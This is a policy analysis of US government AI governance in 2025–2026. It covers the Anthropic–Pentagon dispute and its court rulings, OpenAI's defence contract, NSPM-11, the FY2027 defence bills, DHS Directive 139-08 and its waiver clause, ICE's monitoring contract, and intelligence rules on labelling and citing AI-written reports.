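In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

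Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the limit on surveillance on the grounds that AI allows surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. His objection about weapons might not apply to a better model, but the one about surveillance would stand until new legislation addressed it.

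Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who led the talks, accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operations. In a court declaration, he said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be a serious problem in a military supplier, since an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

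Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

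### The measures against the company

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would have barred a caterer at an Army base from using Claude to keep its accounts.

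Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, under two statutes that let him exclude a risky supplier from sensitive purchases. The legal site Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work.

Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Michael called Anthropic "hostile" in a 2 March memo, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the department, began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software.

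### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
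| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, because the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. Lin found that the remaining complaint, that Anthropic could not be trusted, was based mainly on its criticism of the government in the press. She ruled that the designation violated the First Amendment, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before losing business, and that Hegseth had no authority for his wider ban on contractors' dealings with the company. But she left the department free to choose another supplier.

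The D.C. Circuit looked at an earlier stage, Anthropic's training of the model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" its design. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also accepted the department's wish to make a clean break rather than slowly review each system that used Claude.

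The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on free speech. As Lin found, an installed model cannot change by itself. Anthropic could train the next model to refuse more tasks, but the department tests each new model before approving it, so it would have a chance to notice. On free speech, the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Lin emphasised that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, while the D.C. Circuit emphasised that the department had kept negotiating through years of the company's advocacy.

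Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. She said the majority would let the government blacklist any contractor for honestly enforcing terms the government dislikes. National Law Review suggests that under the majority's reading, a company that can cut off its software when a customer fails to pay could also count as a supply chain risk. That reading seems too broad for a law about sabotage and manipulation, although the law's phrase "any person" suggests that Congress was not thinking only of foreign enemies.

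### Where the case stands in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December.

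Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude, and Lin's ruling blocks them from carrying out Trump's order of 27 February. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer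 did not rule out other uses.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. They allow the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including through personal data that the government buys.

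OpenAI's clause on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's limit, because it prohibits only what the government's rules prohibit. If Pentagon policy allowed a drone to choose and attack targets without further human approval, Anthropic's terms would still have forbidden using Claude for this, but OpenAI's terms would not have forbidden using its models. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a looser policy would not loosen the contract. If that is right, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 could continue to limit the use of OpenAI's models after the Pentagon replaces it.

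The surveillance clause comes closer to what Anthropic wanted. It seems to forbid tracking Americans with purchased location records, a practice that existing law may allow. But the clause begins by referring to applicable law, so the department could argue that it forbids only unlawful surveillance.

OpenAI said it would run its models in its own cloud and keep control of their safety filters. In one respect, this gave it more practical power over the military's use than Anthropic, which had only a contract. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater", according to a press report in the court record. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his judgement deserves some caution. The arrangement may have changed in May, when OpenAI and seven other companies agreed to deploy AI on the department's classified networks.

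### How NSPM-11 answers suppliers' limits

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after the break with Anthropic. The memorandum bars any company from having the ability to disable a system on which missions depend, secretly change it or "prevent use" of it. Agencies must enforce this rule "through contractual clauses or other means". A Council on Foreign Relations analysis connects the rule directly to the Anthropic dispute, as Fudan University notes in its account of the memorandum.

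The rule clearly covers a hidden switch that would let a supplier turn off a model during a war, but it is less clear whether it covers an agency's written promise not to use the model for mass surveillance, since such a promise gives the supplier no technical power. An agency could argue that a right to cancel the licence after a breach would let the supplier "prevent use". It would have a stronger argument against filters that a supplier runs in its own cloud, so OpenAI's original arrangement may be harder to reconcile with the memorandum than Anthropic's was.

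NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The order covers subcontractors too. The Secretary of War and the DNI must direct these terminations for the systems they oversee, and other agency heads must do the same for theirs. They can end a contract for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault but normally obliges the government to pay for work already done.

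Crowell & Moring says the memorandum is aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is a sensible reading of its purpose, but the memorandum never mentions "all lawful uses". A company that politely insisted on one restriction in one contract could argue that it had shown no repeated pattern.

Agency heads can allow exceptions of up to a year where the relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward" national security, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats. They must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The White House did not specify whether they can renew an exception. An agency that depended on Mythos to find weaknesses in its networks could keep the model for a year but could not count on having it longer.

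### Who should decide which uses to allow

Hegseth said suppliers should never hold "any veto power" over the department. A strong democratic argument supports this position. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company, who might loosen a restriction to win business or tighten one to please investors. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer's options would also depend on which company had won the contract.

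Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what a system will do, but a clear contractual limit is fairly predictable, and the department had worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years without calling them a security risk.

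Anthropic's case is strongest on surveillance. Surveillance law developed when following someone took a lot of work. AI can trace a million people's movements from purchased location records with little effort, and without anyone breaking the law if the records were bought legally. A supplier that sees this problem before Congress acts has reasonable grounds to refuse to help, just as a company may decline to make a legal weapon.

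Seventeen former security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. The signers were not neutral, since they included Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, who helped write the Biden rules that Trump rescinded. Their warning about the incentive is still convincing, because a designation threatens far more revenue than losing one contract would. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

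Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic accepts that the department may buy from someone else. They disagree about whether the government may also keep the company out of other contractors' work.

Suppliers' terms are a weak safeguard for the public. Anthropic could not check whether the department obeyed its terms, and its refusal could not stop the department from asking a competitor. The refusal did draw attention to a gap in surveillance law, which Congress can close.

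### What Congress has enacted since 2024

Congress's clearest statement on the use of AI concerns nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three safeguards, which are how weapons function, how messages from commanders are checked, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

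This policy remained in force after NSM-25 and its companion framework ended because only Congress can repeal it. It is narrower than the framework's rule, which also covered the steps that inform a president's decision. If software reported an incoming missile attack and the president ordered a strike without any officer examining the sensor data, the framework's rule would arguably have forbidden this, even if human crews carried out the strike. The statute's words on human action apply only after the president has decided. The word "should" also makes the provision a statement of policy, not a ban, and it contains no penalty.

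Congress has mostly legislated on how the intelligence agencies manage AI. The FY2026 intelligence act, which became law with that year's defence act on 18 December 2025, sets the current duties on chief AI officers, model testing and shared AI systems. A president cannot cancel these duties by memorandum, but none of them forbids a particular use of AI.

Congress has placed more specific duties on the military:

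- Under the FY2024 defence act, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Members should therefore learn of the revision that NSPM-11 ordered even if the public does not.
- The FY2025 act requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The FY2026 act tells the department to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, with some exceptions.

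The first two give Congress information but do not restrict any weapon. The rule on DeepSeek restricts which AI the department can use based on who made it, not on how the department uses it.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

None of the proposals below is law. The most important are in the Senate's version of the FY2027 defence bill, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described in the summer. It would forbid the military to use AI to:

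- decide whether to use a nuclear weapon;
- track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the US;
- plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The bill would also put into law some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons. The department would have to report incidents involving such weapons and give Congress details of its safety testing.

These provisions overlap with both of Anthropic's limits and would apply whichever company supplied the model. They would go further than the 2024 policy on nuclear weapons by forbidding a use outright. Their weakest point is the phrase on human judgment, which matches the standard in the Pentagon's directive. NOTUS notes that the provisions do not explain what that judgment would involve. The bans would apply only to the military, so they would not cover the CIA or the FBI.

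Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, argued that current law is not keeping up with AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy might be out of date within six months. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical tests out of a statute, but it is a weaker objection to requiring that a person decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, because that rule does not depend on how capable the software is. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the last revision of the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions to use force.

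The review of AI labelling in the separate intelligence bill, S. 4615, could lead to better labels but would not itself limit any use of AI.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill on 4 June, Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The article expected the hardest arguments to be over total spending and military action against Iran. Negotiators could easily drop or soften the AI provisions to reach agreement on issues they care about more.

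Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the new Congress would have to introduce them again. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control that day (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Democratic control might help the AI provisions, since several of their strongest supporters are Democrats, but Trump could veto any bill that passes.

Trump has made it harder for Congress to learn what suppliers have agreed to. Crowell & Moring reports that an executive order of 20 November requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. If officials decide that executive privilege protects a communication, the contractor must follow instructions to withhold it. If a committee asked an AI company about its negotiations with the Pentagon over surveillance, the administration could therefore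 decide which messages the committee sees.

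## Homeland Security's 2026 directive: prohibitions that an official can waive

The AI bans in the Senate's defence bill would apply only to the military, and Congress has not passed them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already prohibits some uses of AI under Directive 139-08, which it issued in January 2025. A revision in September 2026 let the department's chief AI officer waive the prohibitions. That same month, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, awarded a contract worth up to $125 million for data and analysis. When planning the contract, ICE had described a service that could monitor a million people.

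### Which parts of the department the directive covers

Two parts of DHS, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the Coast Guard's intelligence arm, belong to the Intelligence Community (IC). ICE does not, although its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), has an Office of Intelligence. The DNI's directive, ICD 505, therefore covers those two parts but not ICE.

Homeland Security's Directive 139-08 applies to AI that the department's intelligence elements use, AI in national security systems and AI that others use on the department's behalf, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Only the department's inspector general is exempt. This scope has mattered more since June 2026, when President Trump rescinded the 2024 Framework. If the Border Patrol runs AI on a classified network today, the most specific prohibitions known to apply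 are the department's own.

### The prohibited uses

Randolph Alles, then the under secretary for management, signed the original directive in the last days of the Biden administration. It replaced a policy statement of August 2023 and prohibited six uses, which FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* and CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025) list. DHS staff could not use AI to:

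- provide the sole basis for an arrest, search or other law enforcement action, a civil penalty, or a denial of government benefits;
- make or support decisions through "unlawful or improper" consideration of traits such as race, religion or disability, or of someone's emotional state or predicted behaviour;
- improperly profile or target people on those grounds, or in retaliation for exercising constitutional rights;
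- carry out "unlawful or improper" monitoring of individuals that was systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale;
- share data or AI outputs with outsiders for uses that break the law or government policy;
- do anything else that breaks the law or government policy.

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* had required department heads to add prohibited categories as needed. DHS wrote Directive 139-08 as a general AI policy, but in national security systems it had much the same effect as adding such categories.

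The 2026 revision kept the rule against relying solely on AI and clarified that using AI to translate or transcribe does not break it. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reported that the revision also kept the rule on monitoring with few changes. That rule now bars improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and improper "predictions of emotional state or future behavior".

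Other changes loosened related safeguards. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now must ensure only that it "complies" with them. The 2025 version required human oversight of any AI used for significant or final decisions, but the revision requires it only for high-impact uses, a category from OMB's civilian memorandum.

That change gives officials a reason to classify a system as less than high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that HSI has already done this for some tools it is developing, on the grounds that their outputs only support decisions and that staff review them first. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that, in July 2026, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for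 travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had previously reported about managing the tool's risks.

### How much depends on "improper"

DHS has used the word "improper" in its rule on monitoring since 2023, and the published accounts of the directive quote no definition. The word presumably covers more than "unlawful", because the 2025 text uses both words.

Suppose ICE wanted to use AI to track every foreign student in Chicago through purchased location records, and its lawyers advised that this was legal. An official who took "improper" to mean "without a legitimate purpose" could approve the project, because ICE is responsible for checking that students obey their visa terms. But if the official took the word to mean "out of proportion to the need", they could reject the project because nearly all the students have done nothing wrong.

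One ICE tool suggests that the department preferred the looser reading. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a "Hurricane Score" in the department's January 2026 inventory. The score estimated the likelihood that a noncitizen in an alternatives-to-detention programme would miss required check-ins, and officers could consider it in their decisions. The rule against improper use of predictions of future behaviour to support decisions was then a year old. DHS listed the tool publicly, so it evidently thought this use was proper.

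ICE later retired what appears to be the same tool without giving a public reason. FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* cites sources who thought the tool had probably helped less than ICE expected. There is no sign that the prohibition played a part.

### The waiver clause

The new clause lets the chief AI officer waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy", including the prohibitions. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that a waiver has no expiry date and that nobody has to notify Congress or the public. The table compares the clause with the waiver rules of the 2024 Framework.

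| | 2024 Framework, until June 2026 | Directive 139-08, as revised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Minimum practices for a specific system, but never a prohibition | Any requirement, including a prohibition |
| Grounds | A written finding that following the practice would increase risks, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security | No fixed test, but the officer must record technical and operational reasons |
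| Time limit | One year, renewable | None |
| Consultation | Civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials" | Relevant officials |
| Reporting | To the department head and the national security adviser within three days, with a public count each year | No notice to Congress or the public |

The two sets of rules are most similar on consultation, since neither guaranteed that a privacy officer would see a waiver before it took effect. The DHS officer also has fewer people to consult, because the department cut most of its civil rights staff in 2025.

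A waiver cannot authorise anything that breaks a law, a regulation or government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer cannot use one to excuse ICE from OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI or to approve surveillance that NSPM-11 forbids. This limit would have been much stronger for national security systems before June 2026, when government-wide policy still included the nine prohibitions of the 2024 Framework.

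The waiver clause probably matters less for the rule on monitoring than its critics fear. That rule covers only improper monitoring, and a waiver cannot make unlawful monitoring lawful, so a waiver could only permit monitoring that is lawful but improper. To grant one, an official would have to state in writing that the department was about to do something it considered improper. Deciding that the monitoring was proper would be far easier and would need no waiver.

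The rule against relying solely on AI has no such word for officials to reinterpret. Even if no other law or policy prohibited it, ICE would need a waiver to let software issue fines by itself.

### The monitoring contract

The contract went to Thomson Reuters Special Services, a subsidiary of the company that owns the Reuters news agency. It runs until 29 September 2031, and ICE received only one offer, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*. ICE had bought a similar service from CACI under a contract that began in 2020 and also required the ability to watch a million people.

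Most of the public detail comes from a document in which ICE justified awarding the new contract without competition. ICE dropped that plan in August and took the document down. According to Biometric Update's *ICE withdraws $125M sole-source Thomson Reuters surveillance data deal*, the document described continuous monitoring of up to one million people or entities, automatic alerts and "model-based risk scoring". The service would combine court and arrest records with property records, location data and, on request, social media. ICE has not published the final requirement, so the system it is now buying may differ.

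Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services* found that ICE had placed seven orders worth about $27.65 million by early December. The largest, for $19.65 million, came from ICE's Office of Intelligence, and work on it began on 30 November. The public description of that order reveals little about what ICE is buying.

When FedScoop asked about the directive, an ICE spokesperson replied that "to the extent that" the contractor uses AI, ICE's chief information officer's staff "will assess" whether the use is consistent with Directive 139-08. The spokesperson confirmed that ICE considers itself bound by the directive, but did not confirm that anyone had assessed the system before ICE signed the contract. Asked separately about safeguards against abuse, a DHS spokesperson declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods".

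Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote in April, before the award, that its investigative products "are not surveillance tools" and that it monitors customers' use and cuts off those who misuse them. The first claim fits a database in which an investigator looks up one suspect, but not a service that monitors a million names and sends an alert when something changes.

### The facts that would decide whether the prohibition applies

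The directive covers only AI, and some of this work may not need it. Ordinary software can match a list of names against new arrest records and send an alert, but a model that scores people's risk would almost certainly count as AI. ICE's May 2025 objectives included hiring data scientists to build predictive models, but the published orders do not show whether it has asked for any yet.

ICE has also not explained how it would choose the million people. Watching people who have ignored deportation orders is easier to defend as proper than watching everyone who holds a student visa. The July document listed several purposes, including investigating immigration fraud and what it called "voters fraud", according to 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’*.

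HSI's recent work on elections gives some reason for concern. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* reported that HSI's records show it had received about 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department by late May 2026 and had investigated more than 120 nonprofit organisations. Many of the reports describe inquiries that found nothing against their subjects. If ICE monitored people because they had helped others register to vote, it could breach the prohibition on retaliation as well as the one on monitoring. No public record shows that ICE has used the new contract for this.

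ICE's stated aim for prediction comes very close to the wording of the prohibition. In 2025 the agency told companies that it wanted help "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". A tool that finds a forged invoice detects past fraud, but one that estimates who will commit fraud next year predicts behaviour. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that research shows nobody can consistently predict who will become a criminal. If that is right, a score predicting who will commit fraud would be hard to call proper, even if its purpose was legitimate.

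Finally, ICE would break the rule against relying solely on AI if it arrested someone based only on an alert's score. If an agent checks the person's file first, the arrest probably complies, even if the agent would never have opened the file without the score.

Peter Hatch, who helps run HSI's Office of Intelligence, said in November that his staff have to verify AI outputs at every step because defendants can demand to see them in court. That scrutiny protects criminal defendants, but it offers much less protection to people ICE deports without a criminal trial and none to people ICE monitors but never charges.

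On the public evidence, the system that ICE described matches every term in the prohibition except "improper". A million people is a large scale, and the system's aims include prediction. The agency that wants the system will be the first to judge whether it is proper.

### The arguments over the waiver power

Bowman objected that the chief AI officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", because a capable officer could write a justification that explained away any conflict with other policies. Her point is stronger for policies, where the officer would in effect be judging their own waiver, than for statutes and the Constitution, which courts can enforce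 if someone affected learns of the waiver.

Bowman also worried about a new instruction for DHS to share its AI models across the department. One part of DHS might reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. Under ICE's 2025 objectives, the government would own models trained on its data, so a model built to find customs fraud could later help select people for deportation.

DHS does not appear to have published a defence of the clause, but a reasonable one exists. Suppose that after a hurricane the department's disaster agency receives 500,000 claims, and AI identifies 20,000 as duplicates. Under the rule against denying benefits solely on AI output, staff must look at each duplicate. At three minutes apiece, that would take 1,000 hours while other families wait. A waiver limited to duplicates, with an easy appeal, would probably do more good than harm.

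The department's leaders wrote the prohibitions, so they could also repeal one. A waiver for one documented case is a smaller step, and it identifies the official responsible. It is also more honest than stretching a word's meaning to avoid admitting an exception.

A waiver power could even allow stricter prohibitions. The 2024 list allowed no waivers, but it used words such as "solely" and "justified" that left agencies room to avoid the rules. DHS added a waiver but kept the vague word "improper" in its prohibition on large-scale monitoring of individuals. With a waiver available for emergencies, it could have removed that word and banned such monitoring outright.

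None of these arguments requires a waiver to be indefinite or secret from Congress. The hurricane waiver could expire once the agency had paid the claims, and DHS could report it to Congress without helping anyone commit fraud.

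## Intelligence reports written by AI

No published rule bars an intelligence agency from sending policymakers a report written entirely by AI, although the Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from arresting someone solely because of an AI output. Until June 2026 the 2024 Framework required a clear warning on such a report, and ICD 505 in most cases still requires agencies to tell readers about AI's role. These rules work fairly well when AI writes the whole report, but badly when a person writes it from material that AI selected.

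### The standards for analysis and sourcing

A 2004 intelligence reform act required ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, meaning completed analysis for policymakers rather than raw reports from spies or intercepts. The Belfer Center (2024) traces the directive ICD 203 to that act. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources.

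ICD 203 also sets nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts should describe their sources and methods, separate information from assumptions, and consider other explanations. They must also express probability in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. A language model might write "likely" just because the word is common in intelligence reports, and the reader could not tell that nobody had estimated a probability.

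The directive does not mention AI or require a human author. It was clearly written with people in mind, since it tells analysts to be aware of their own assumptions. But it makes each agency head responsible for applying the standards to the agency's products, so a report by an AI could comply if it was good enough. The standard on describing methods arguably calls for disclosing that an AI wrote the report.

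A companion ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote for each source on which a judgment depends, with enough detail for a reader to find it. AI models sometimes invent sources, and anyone who looks up the endnote will discover this. In a crisis, an agency can send the report first and add the endnotes within 30 days.

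ICD 206 defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". This could be read as requiring somebody to check every report before it goes out, although the phrase appears only in a glossary and does not specify that a human must do the checking. Read literally, the definition also excludes reports that nobody reviewed and so exempts them from the citation rules, which ODNI can hardly have intended.

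### Citing AI as a source

On 2 December 2024 ODNI issued a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, on citing open-source and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and that it covers both generative AI and models that classify things. According to MeriTalk, it applies to purely open-source analysis and to analysis that mixes open and secret sources.

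Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader needs to judge. The same model can give different answers when the prompt or settings change, so analysts must record enough detail to show what the tool contributed. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's examples, in which the citation names the platform and quotes a prompt asking for a formal report on Beijing.

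A citation like that is much more useful than an "AI-generated" label, because a sceptical reader can see what the analyst asked for. It does not prove the answer was right, and the same prompt may produce a different answer next time. ICD 206 partly deals with this by requiring agencies to keep a record, usually for at least a year, of sources that change or disappear.

The standard's main limit is its focus on public and commercial information. It does not clearly cover an agency's own model that summarises secret cables.

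### The two rules of the 2024 Framework

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* contained two rules on AI-written reports. The first, one of its nine prohibitions, barred agencies from disseminating reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that let the reader recognise this. Under the second, using AI as "a sole means" of producing and disseminating finished intelligence was presumed to be high-impact.

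An agency could therefore send policymakers finished analysis written entirely by AI, if it labelled the analysis and followed the minimum practices, which included human oversight. A chief AI officer could waive those practices but not the labelling requirement.

An agency could have met the requirement for human oversight of reports with no human author by supervising the system instead of reading each report. If someone read and corrected each report, AI was arguably no longer the sole means of producing it, and neither rule applied.

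The warning also did not show which of the report's 50 sentences was wrong, so a Cabinet member who saw it would know to be careful but would still have to find the error.

### ICD 505's broader duty to tell readers

Twelve weeks later the DNI signed ICD 505, which requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when intelligence data are "produced or substantially influenced" by the Intelligence Community's AI. The directive does not use the word "solely", and an analyst's edits do not remove this duty if the AI's influence is still substantial.

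Agencies need not give notice if operational needs, security, or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. This exception makes sense if a label would reveal to a foreign government that the US can process a certain kind of intercept by machine. It is harder to see why secrecy would prevent an agency from telling the President. The directive does not name an official to decide when an exception applies or require a record of the decision.

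Intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis derived from AI. This means they cannot blame the model, but it does not specify who is responsible when one person runs the model, another forwards its report and a third approves the system. Where relevant, agencies must also design their AI so that staff can comply with ICD 203 and ICD 206, and must keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable.

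ICD 505's exemption for free public AI also applies to its labeling requirement. If an analyst had a free chatbot write an unclassified background paper, ICS 206-01 might require a citation, but ICD 505 would not require a label.

### Three invented cases

The table applies these rules to three ways of using AI in a report for policymakers.

| Case | Warning under the 2024 Framework | Presumed high-impact under the 2024 Framework | Notice under ICD 505 |
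|---|---|---|---|
| An officer forwards an AI summary without reading it | Required | Yes, if it was finished intelligence | Required, with exceptions |
| An analyst edits an AI draft | Probably not required | Probably not | Required if AI's influence is substantial, with exceptions |
| An analyst writes a report from messages that AI selected | Not required | No | Unclear |

Suppose a model condenses 40 human-written cables into a two-page summary, and a duty officer forwards it to the White House without reading it. The sensible reading of the prohibition on reports based "solely on AI outputs" is that it applied when no person had exercised judgment between the model and the reader. The agency might have argued that the summary was based on the cables, but almost every AI report draws on data from somewhere, so that reading would have left the prohibition with almost nothing to cover.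 If the officer wrongly believed that a colleague had checked the summary, however, the agency could have argued that it lacked the "intent or purpose" that all the prohibitions required.

If a model wrote a five-page assessment and an analyst spent 20 minutes correcting names and softening two sentences, the 2024 Framework probably required no warning because the assessment was no longer solely the work of AI. This gave agencies a poor incentive, since a quick edit could remove the warning without making the conclusions more reliable. The analyst might have checked only whether the model's conclusion sounded plausible, not whether the evidence could support a different one. ICD 505 handles this case better because the AI's influence would still be substantial after a light edit.

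An agency intercepts 10,000 messages from a country whose army is massing at a border. Of these, 100 suggest an attack, 100 suggest a training exercise, and the rest are irrelevant. A triage tool was trained on past cases in which analysts marked warnings of attack as important. It forwards 90 of the messages that suggest an attack but only 10 of those that suggest an exercise.

The analyst reads all 100 forwarded messages carefully and writes every word of the report. Of those messages, 90 suggest an attack, so if the analyst crudely treats that share as a probability, the report will describe an attack as "very likely". The full set of messages is evenly split, which the same method would rate as a "roughly even chance" on ICD 203's scale. Every endnote is genuine, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem.

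The 2024 prohibition did not apply to this report because a person wrote it, and the presumption about finished intelligence did not apply either. The agency might still have had to treat the tool as high-impact under the Framework's general test if the tool's output was a principal basis for a decision with significant risks. But the agency could have argued that the principal basis was the analyst's judgment. An analyst can correct a bad sentence in an AI's draft. The AI may have affected this report's conclusion more than it would have by drafting the report, because the analyst could not weigh messages they never saw.

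ICD 505 could cover the report, because selecting the evidence can substantially influence what an analyst writes. But if agencies applied that reading consistently, they would have to label almost everything once triage tools became common, and readers would soon ignore the label. Readers would learn more from a short statement that software had selected 100 of 10,000 messages. That statement could go in the optional summary of a report's source strengths and weaknesses that ICD 206 already provides for.

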